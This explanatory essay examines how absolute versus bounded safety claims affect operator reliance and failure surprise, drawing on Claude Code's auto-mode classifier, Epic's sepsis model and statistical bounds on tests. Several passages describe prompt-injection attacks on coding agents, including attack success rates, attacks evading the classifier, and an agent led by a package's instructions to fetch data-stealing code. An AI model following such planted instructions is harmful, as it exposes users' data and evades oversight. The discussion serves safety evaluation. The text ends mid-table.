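# How overstated safety guarantees shape operator reliance and failure surprise

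## Safety claims, reliance and surprise

A safety claim is a statement about how well a system, or a safeguard built into it, prevents some kind of harm. Vendors make such claims to buyers, and engineers make them to the managers who approve a system. Some version of the claim eventually reaches the operators, meaning anyone who uses, supervises or depends on an automated system and could check or override it. Operators cannot check everything. What they leave unchecked depends partly on what they believe the system will catch, and with a new system that belief may rest on little more than the claim.

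Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a current example. It uses a language model to write software and run commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve commands one at a time. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier identifies dangerous commands and approves the others. Anthropic's web page *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this safeguard both without qualification and with a measured success rate. In a notice added in October, the company wrote that "risky ones are blocked". The article below the notice reports that the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled study by the company, and ends with a warning that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

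### Absolute and bounded claims

An absolute prevention claim, such as "blocks dangerous commands", is a statement that a system stops a kind of harm, with no rate, conditions or exceptions. A bounded detection claim gives the rate at which a system catches a kind of harm, the uncertainty in that rate, and the conditions under which it applies. "Caught 89 of 100 in our test" is only partly bounded. It includes a rate and mentions a test, but a reader cannot tell which commands counted as dangerous or how much the rate might change with a different set of commands.

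Even so, the reader can subtract the rate from 100% to get the miss rate, the share of real hazards that a safeguard lets through. Here, 11% of dangerous commands got through. The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison pointed to the missing 11% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), while agreeing that the classifier is better than asking people to approve every action. Neither description of auto mode includes the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a safeguard flags, or the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Residual risk depends on the miss rate, how often hazards arise, and whether anybody looks at what the safeguard let through.

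Most real claims fall between the absolute and the bounded. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published at the feature's launch in March 2026, promised less risk than skipping all permission checks, a comparison that could hold at almost any miss rate. In *Running auto mode in production*, a page of customer stories on the company's site, Vorwerck (2026) wrote that auto mode's classifier blocks actions that "look potentially harmful", which is a small hedge because an action can do harm without looking harmful. Anthropic also describes a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier is "designed to never approve". This wording is absolute, but it describes the classifier's design and not its performance. Cat Wu of Anthropic had told a conference audience, in a remark quoted by Willison, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", but "pretty much" sets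 no testable bound. All four statements concern the same safeguard, and an operator who reads them still has to form a single working belief about it.

### From evidence to outcome

A safety claim is one step in a chain from testing to outcomes, and overstatement can enter at every step. Tests produce evidence, and somebody turns the evidence into a claim. Operators form a belief from the claim, and the belief influences how much they check. Their checking and the safeguard together determine which hazards end in harm.

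A test overstates how well a safeguard works when the hazards in the test are easier to catch than those in use. The study behind the 89% used clearly dangerous commands, and that rate may not hold for subtle ones. A test with harder hazards can understate how well a safeguard works. Anthropic measured a 7% miss rate against synthetic attacks built to defeat the classifier, and warns readers not to take that as the miss rate on real traffic.

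Qualifications drop out between the evidence and the claim. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) coined the term "uncertainty laundering" for when weakly supported AI output becomes a polished document that no longer shows how uncertain it was. A test report can lose its caveats in the same way when it becomes a slide and then a product page.

Readers can exaggerate a safety claim themselves. Someone who learns that a safeguard catches 89% of dangerous commands may remember only that it is safe, or may apply the figure to hazards that nobody measured. Checking can also fall further than operators' beliefs justify, because auto mode removes the approval prompts. Even an operator who fully accepts that the safeguard misses 11% of dangerous commands has to decide to check without being prompted. A drop in checking after such a launch is therefore weak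 evidence of the claim's effect, because removing the prompts would have reduced checking whatever the company had written.

Finally, outcomes feed back into the evidence for safety claims. The software company Gusto found a denial by the classifier in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, and Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a count of denials does not distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones, and it excludes the commands that got through, which often leave no record as misses. If later safety claims cite the count, they will do so without anyone having measured the miss rate.

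A little arithmetic shows why belief about the miss rate matters so much for checking. Let *p* be the share of commands that are dangerous, *m* the safeguard's miss rate, *h* the chance that a human check catches a dangerous command, and *L* the loss if it runs. When *p* is small, checking one command that the safeguard has passed saves on average about

*p* × *m* × *h* × *L*,

and the check is worth making when that exceeds its cost. If *m* is zero the product is zero, however large *L* is. An operator who takes an absolute claim literally has no reason to check anything, a change to a live database included. If *m* is 0.11, the answer depends on the stakes. Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed, reasons in much this way: for work on production infrastructure he leaves auto mode and verifies each step by hand, because he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a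 mistake could be.

The same formula can also favour less checking. Where stakes are low, or where people are poor at spotting the hazard, the burden of a manual check may outweigh its benefit. Relying on a safeguard is an error only when people rely on it more than its actual protection warrants.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a multidisciplinary review by Lee and See (2004), distinguishes trust from reliance, though everyday speech calls both "trust". Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour that depends on the system, such as not checking its output. They use a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour when circumstances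 permit. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on. By the same logic, an overloaded operator may rely on a system they doubt. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what operators checked.

Calibration is the match between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust." They also describe specificity, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Absolute safety claims discourage specific trust because they cover every hazard and condition at once. If a claim gave a separate rate for each kind of hazard, an operator could rely on the safeguard for one kind and keep checking for another.

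Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust: the system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. "Blocks dangerous commands" mainly describes purpose, while the 89% figure describes performance. They report that trust with only one basis can be volatile, so trust based only on a slogan would be liable to break the first time an event contradicts it.

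The standard terms for inappropriate reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They say misuse happens when people unknowingly violate an assumption the automation depends on. An absolute safety claim makes that easy because it leaves the assumptions out. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse (2002)* adds two causes that are relevant to how safety claims are worded. Operators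 may not recognise that a manual alternative exists, or they may misjudge how useful each option is.

False alarms commonly cause disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 commands, it raises 89 genuine alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are genuine. An operator who has heard only about the 89% detection rate may conclude that the classifier is broken.

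Some researchers doubt that calibration is the right goal. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that it requires a known right answer against which to judge the machine. They accept calibration for well-defined problems but reject it where goals and options are unclear, as in much medical or legal advice. Their objection has limited force against a safeguard with a defined target, since a tester can plant a dangerous command and see whether the classifier stops it. It has more force where the harm depends on what the user wanted, because there is then no agreed miss rate to compare anyone's beliefs with.

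### Automation bias and complacency

Overreliance can take the form of automation bias, in which an operator follows an automated cue instead of checking for themselves. This leads to errors of omission, when the operator misses a hazard because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when the operator acts on a wrong cue. In auto mode, an operator would make an error of omission by overlooking a harmful command that the classifier had passed, and an error of commission by abandoning a correct repair because the classifier had wrongly blocked it.

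Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has worked well so far. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, in a single model of attention. In the studies it reviews, complacency appeared when operators had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Complacency therefore depends partly on workload, so rewording safety claims cannot eliminate it.

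Operators become complacent only after a system has worked well for them, but a safety claim can affect how they use it from their first day. If people new to a system already check it less because of what someone told them, complacency cannot explain the reduced checking.

### Situational and fundamental surprise

When a safeguard fails, the people relying on it have to notice the failure, work out what happened, and decide how far to rely on the safeguard again. Failure surprise is the gap between the failure they thought possible and the one that occurs, together with its effects on detection, diagnosis and later trust. Zvi Lanir, who studied the surprise attack on Israel in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, distinguished situational surprise, an event that people thought possible but did not expect at that time, from fundamental surprise, an event that shows that they misunderstood the system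 or themselves.

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) repeat an apocryphal story that Lanir used to explain the difference between situational and fundamental surprise. The lexicographer Noah Webster comes home early and finds his wife in the arms of a servant. "You surprised me," she says, and Webster replies that she has astonished him. Her surprise was situational because she had always known he might walk in, and a warning about his return would have prevented it. Webster's was fundamental because he had to revise his whole idea of his marriage, which no single piece of information could have prevented. *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* gives a shorter example, in which winning the lottery is a situational surprise for someone who bought a ticket and a fundamental one for someone who did not.

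A single failure can be both a situational and a fundamental surprise. Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, describe a 67-hour computer outage at a large teaching hospital. It began when a network component broke, which was a situational surprise because the hospital had lost all its systems once before, 13 years earlier. Staff replaced the component, but the system still would not start, because an abandoned project had left behind software that nobody knew about and had changed the permissions on the start-up files. This was a fundamental surprise because it refuted the belief that the computer department understood its own systems. However, people had already accepted the simpler explanation of a broken part, and few outside the department learned the deeper lesson.

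Some events are hard to classify as situational or fundamental surprises. Woods and colleagues, following Lanir, list the 1973 war as a fundamental surprise for Israel. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, calls it situational because the Egyptian and Syrian armies were already the main focus of Israeli intelligence. Bar classifies a surprise by whether the threat was already known, whereas Lanir considers whether the event overturned people's view of themselves. Lanir's test is better for safety claims because they shape operators' view of their own protection.

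This is why an absolute claim tends to turn situational surprises into fundamental ones. A miss can catch an operator off guard even if they believe that the safeguard misses 11% of dangerous commands, but it fits that belief. If they believe that the safeguard blocks every dangerous command, a single miss refutes the belief, and a miss is likely. If the test rate held in use and misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.89ⁿ after *n* dangerous commands, or about 69% after ten and 90% after twenty. The operator with the absolute belief may also be slower to diagnose the problem, because a miss by the safeguard is not among the first explanations they would consider.

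The tendency has exceptions. Someone who never took the vendor's words literally will not be surprised when they prove false. A stated rate also does not prepare operators for failures outside the test conditions. Willison describes a possible case in which an agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch a second package that steals data, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. An operator who thought the 89% covered such attacks could be as surprised as one who had heard only the word "blocks".

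### Wording or experience

The argument so far assumes that the wording of a claim changes what operators do, but operators might learn how reliable a system is by using it, whatever they were told at the start. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that depends on its history. If a few days of use outweigh that initial description, careful wording still makes the claim more accurate but hardly affects how much operators check the system.

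How quickly operators can learn a safeguard's reliability from experience depends on how often it visibly fails. Suppose again that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that the safeguard misses 11% of those. A miss then occurs about once in 9,000 commands. A perfect safeguard would always get through 1,000 commands without a miss, but this one would also do so about 90% of the time, so a clean run barely helps an operator tell whether the safeguard blocks every dangerous command or only 89% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly suggest, in a conceptual sketch without measurements, that severe failures may be too rare to correct "calibration debt", their term for a growing mismatch between actual and warranted reliance. Where failures are frequent and easy to see, experience should outweigh the claim much sooner.

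Experimenters can test whether the wording of a safety claim has a lasting effect on reliance by describing the same system differently to different groups and measuring how much each group checks it. If experience dominates, the groups should converge within a modest number of trials. If wording matters, the difference should persist until the first failure, and the groups should react differently to that failure.

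## Working out what the test results support

A safety claim can be only as accurate as the interpretation of the test results behind it. The arithmetic is short, and most errors come from the assumptions used to convert a count from one test into a rate for other people's use of the system.

### Misses and false alarms

Testers of a safeguard sort each case by whether a hazard was present and whether the safeguard flagged it, which gives four counts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports enough figures to work out all four for the Epic Sepsis Model, a product of the health-records company Epic Systems. The model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and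 treated a score of 6 or higher as an alarm.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The miss rate, from the sepsis column, is 67% (1,709 of 2,552), and the false alarm rate, from the column beside it, is 17% (6,128 of 35,903). The rows show that about 12% of alarms were genuine and about 95% of the stays without an alarm were free of sepsis. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 95%, which sounds reassuring, but software that never raised an alarm would score 93% on the same measure because sepsis occurred in only 7% of stays.

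A safeguard's false-alarm rate and miss rate mean little separately, since a safeguard that blocked every action would miss no dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how designers trade one for the other. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the filter flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

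The false alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions, but the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous ones, because Anthropic had to wait for its agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, of which the classifier missed 5.7%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 7%. This estimate is more precise, but it covers only synthetic examples of one kind of dangerous action.

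### From a miss rate to residual risk

A miss rate becomes a forecast once somebody multiplies it by the number of hazards the safeguard will meet:

expected misses = uses × hazard frequency × miss rate.

Over 1,000,000 uses with one hazard in every 10,000, a safeguard with a 5% miss rate meets 100 hazards and misses an average of 5. If misses are independent, the actual number will be between 1 and 10 about 98% of the time, and the chance of no misses is below 1%.

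The hazard frequency is often the least certain of the three inputs. A tester who plants hazards can measure the miss rate but not how often hazards arise in use. If the true frequency is one in 1,000, the forecast rises from 5 misses to 50, a far larger increase than most improvements to the safeguard could offset.

Scale matters as much. An operator who makes 10,000 uses a year at the original rates can expect 0.05 misses, or about one every twenty years. A vendor with a million such operators can expect 50,000 misses a year, even though "It blocks dangerous commands" would match nearly every operator's experience that year.

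There will be fewer harms than misses if operators catch some of what gets through. Severity must be assessed separately, because deleting five scratch files and deleting five databases both count as five misses.

### The rule of three

A test with no failures at all is easy to misread, because the observed rate is 0% and the true rate almost never is. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

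(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it has a long history in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Eypasch and colleagues argued in 1995 for reporting upper bounds on the rates of complications that had not yet occurred. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would have been unlikely. The bound is not a best estimate of the rate or a sign that the rate is that high.

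*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests in which evaluators try to draw harmful output from a language model. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, and finding none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. The paper also calculates that if a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000, a benchmark of 313 prompts will still produce no harmful outputs 73% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest test suite in the paper's review had 2,100.

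The bound depends on the confidence level, so a claim should state that level. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing learned control policies, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the claim requires 59 trials. A single failure raises the requirement at 90% confidence to 77. Testers who check the bound after every trial and stop as soon as it meets their target need a stricter formula, because each check gives them another chance to stop on a lucky run.

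The number of trials also depends on what counts as one trial. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a check of an AI evaluation method produced no false detections in 20 components, which put an upper bound of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Dividing the same material into 54 smaller units also produced no false detections and lowered the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety finding on the 20 components and treats the 54-unit result as descriptive.

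### No successes in 720 attempts

The upper bound that a much-quoted result supports depends on whether each run or each scenario counts as an independent trial. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against any of three of its models running in auto mode. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, the test contains only 72 independent trials, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

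The right bound probably lies between these two, because language models vary from run to run, but a scenario that fails once is more likely than average to fail again. Survey statisticians account for this with a correlation ρ between repeats of the same scenario. For ten repeats, the effective number of trials is 720 / (1 + 9ρ). A correlation of 0.1 gives about 379 trials and a bound of 0.8%, and 0.5 gives about 131 trials and a bound of 2.3%. But ρ can't be estimated from these results, because with no failures they don't vary. Without other evidence about the repeats, the cautious bound is 4%.

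Some of that evidence may exist, because the same attacks succeeded 42 times in 720 (5.83%) against a competing agent from OpenAI with its own automated reviewer. Those successes could have come from anywhere between five and 42 scenarios. A breakdown by scenario would show how strongly the results of repeated attempts cluster, at least for that agent. The 42 successes also show that the attacks can work, which makes the result of zero successes more informative than it would be if the attacks had never worked on any agent.

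The zero is much weaker evidence about auto mode itself. With auto mode off, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce 0.65 successes on average, and none at all about half the time. Zero successes would therefore be unsurprising even without the classifier. Anthropic cautions that the results measure the underlying model more than a product's full set of safeguards. The result does support a claim about the model and auto mode together. Attackers had no successes in 72 scenarios with ten runs each, which suggests a success rate below about 4% for scenarios like these.

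Public discussion soon went well beyond that. Willison quoted a Twitter suggestion that the announcement should have been about "defeating" the underlying problem, and replied that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved it.

### The Epic sepsis model

A measured rate applies only to "scenarios like these", and Epic's sepsis model shows how much a result can change when the cases do. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In its information sheet, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

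The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, attributed the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which differ between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the developers had trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded alarms that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. It answered a different question from the Michigan study, which measured how well the model identified sepsis before clinicians acted. A hospital buying an early warning system needs to know the latter.

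In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Epic objected that the study had skipped the local tuning needed before real use and had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The objection about tuning is fair. The objection about the threshold applies only to false alarms, because a higher threshold could not have reduced the 1,709 misses. Identifying the 183 patients, who had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, is a real potential benefit, but the model raised about 38 alarms for each of them.

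Michigan's figure did not hold at other hospitals either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external evaluations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that rejected the model on Michigan's evidence alone could have made the same kind of mistake as one that bought it on Epic's.

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a new type of model that each hospital could tune to its own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside evidence agreed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The new version beat the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one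 where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold for catching 60% | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were genuine | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% | 20% |

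A hospital cannot safely use another hospital's settings. Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model does better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those that begin in hospital, and the mix varies between sites. They advise every hospital to validate the model locally.

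On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour when a blood count was not yet available. This excluded some patients with sepsis from the study, and at Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases (last column). A hospital that wants to know how many of its septic patients will get no warning would need to count the excluded cases as misses, which lowers the share caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

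The result also depends on the unit of counting. The 60% applies to whole encounters, which count as caught if one score was high at any time before onset. When the researchers checked whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the same thresholds caught 25% to 44%, and only 2% to 4% of the high scores were right. These lower figures apply to a nurse who answers alarms one at a time.

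### How low a failure rate testing can show

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. They also noted that some systems need failure rates too low for any feasible test to demonstrate, even if the test matches real use perfectly.

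Critical systems in civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less strict than it looks, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing.

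Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would still give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

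Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the frequent bugs early, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average running time between failures less than fourfold.

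They also derived what a clean record says about the future. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, should put the chance that it runs for a further time *t* at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An observer who was already very confident in the program can reach a higher figure, but most of that assurance comes from the prior belief, not from the test. Only someone who already more or less believed that a program would probably run for a million hours could conclude so from 1,000 hours of testing.

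Other evidence could support such a belief, but it is seldom strong enough to justify it. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next project fails. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Any argument that combines these sources can itself be faulty, and Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even costly analyses often are.

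These limits depend on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to show that it met the aircraft standard. They doubted that many real-time systems are like this. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt was now whether the simulation is faithful and whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. They also rejected the fixed ceilings, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them.

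Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect oppose assigning probabilities to design faults, and think it wastes money and invites self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between rival methods of assurance still depends on which one leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. Their 1993 paper also describes a way to avoid needing such extreme reliability. British nuclear guidance at the time let designers assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate protection.

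A few hundred suitable cases are enough to measure a miss rate of around 5% reasonably well. But no finite test can show that a safeguard "blocks every dangerous command", which means a miss rate of zero. Even if the safeguard misses none of *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, which is always above zero.

### Opponents and new versions

All of these calculations assume that future hazards resemble a random draw from the hazards in the test, but an opponent does not choose attacks at random. Suppose one of 72 attack scenarios always worked and the other 71 never did. The average success rate would be 1.4%, but an opponent who found the one that worked could use it every time. Against an opponent, the average matters less than the worst case, which a sample of typical attacks may not include.

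Attackers can also tune their attacks to the system they are targeting. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test had been optimised against an older Anthropic model that was not among those tested. The test is therefore a fair check of whether protection extends to unfamiliar attacks, but it does not measure what someone could achieve by practising on the current model. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported later in August that attacks outside the 72 scenarios succeeded in three or four of five runs. Five runs are far too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that the zero rate in the test did not extend to every attack.

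Accidental hazards can also be new. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next session will bring a type of failure testers have never seen. Its methods draw on an old statistical idea that the number of types seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 30 types of failure have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new type is roughly 30/3,000, or 1%. The researchers checked their bounds by repeatedly sampling 3,000 sessions from a set of 4,961 whose failures they already knew. The guarantee holds only while new sessions come from the same population as the tested ones, so it is better suited to rare accidents than to deliberate attacks.

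Measured rates go out of date when the software changes. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only a long period of further operation can show that it hasn't. For example, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened its classifier, and the miss rate across all the test attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic could accurately describe the update as safer, since it was a clear improvement overall, but an operator whose work resembled that 2% would have lost protection.

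Comparisons between products go out of date just as quickly. In its footnote to the 720 attempts, Anthropic gives the exact versions of both coding agents and adds that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer a week earlier, which could change the results. Readers also can't measure progress by comparing figures from different tests. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in one test and 11% of planted commands in a later one, but both the software and the cases had changed, so the drop does not show that the classifier improved.

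### Signs that a claim outruns its tests

A missing sample size is the easiest warning sign to spot. "0%" could mean none in 10 or, after rounding, 4 in 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked for zero or near-zero results in AI developers' own reports and found that they counted different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's difficulty. None of these numbers can be used directly in the rule of three. The audit used one early document per developer, so it cannot show how common the practice is.

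A claim may also include an impressive statistic that is not a miss rate. The AUC in Epic's information sheet summarised performance over all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one, and the AUC alone is not enough to work out how many patients the model will miss at that threshold. Overall accuracy can also hide a high miss rate when hazards are rare, and so can a count of threats blocked.

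A missing description of the test cases is the hardest omission to notice, because the number looks complete without it. Epic's figures were correct for its own definition of sepsis, and a buyer could have discovered the problem only by asking how the company decided who was septic and when. Wong, Otles and colleagues, quoted by McKnight's Senior Living, complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents" that may not reflect performance in practice.

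These omissions do not prove that a safeguard is poor, and the missing figures may exist in another document. If the vendor cannot supply them, a buyer can run a small test before relying on the safeguard. If the buyer plants 59 independent hazards of a kind that matters locally and the safeguard catches them all, the result supports a miss rate below 5% for that kind of hazard at 95% confidence.

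## Building the safety argument and looking for what would defeat it

If a safeguard catches all 59 hazards planted in a test, someone still has to argue that it will work in real use, which means arguing that the planted hazards resemble real ones and that the safeguard will be running wherever a real one could arise. In high-risk industries, engineers write this reasoning down in an assurance case, or safety case. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, defines a safety case in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, as Hawkins (2025) recounts in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*.

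### A small assurance case

Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Notes attached to the claim specify the pump and define "routine use" and "adequately safe". The pump is adequately safe if the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The argument then makes one sub-claim for each hazard in the pump's hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Engineers keep dividing the sub-claims until they can support each one directly with evidence.

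An assurance case for an AI tool can have the same structure. Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a coding agent, which comes with a classifier that inspects commands before they run. A first draft of the case might look like this:

- Top claim: the classifier prevents the agent from deleting production data, the live data that customers depend on.
- Sub-claim: every command from the agent passes through the classifier. Evidence: a review of the configuration.
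- Sub-claim: the classifier flags every command that would delete production data. Evidence: a test with 300 planted commands, all of them flagged.
- Sub-claim: a flagged command cannot run. Evidence: a review of the code that does the blocking.
- Assumptions: the planted commands resemble those in real use, and the company will run the version that the testers tested.

Safety cases draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1950s account of argument. In Toulmin's scheme, data support a claim through a warrant, the reason the data bear on the claim. An argument can also include rebuttals, which are exceptions to the claim, and a qualifier, which states how certain the claim is. The word "prevents" allows for no exceptions or uncertainty. The draft also relies on an unstated warrant, that a classifier which flags every planted command will flag every dangerous command in use.

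Uncertainty accumulates as the argument branches. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the three sub-claims, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85%, because the three 5% chances of error may not overlap.

### From "prevents" to a bounded claim

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would cast doubt on a step in an assurance case. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) sort defeaters by what they target, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the conclusion, such as that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, for example that Tweety is a bat. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is true, for example that Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is too young to do so.

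Reviewers of the coding agent might come up with four defeaters.

| Part of the case | Defeater | What the reviewers find |
|---|---|---|
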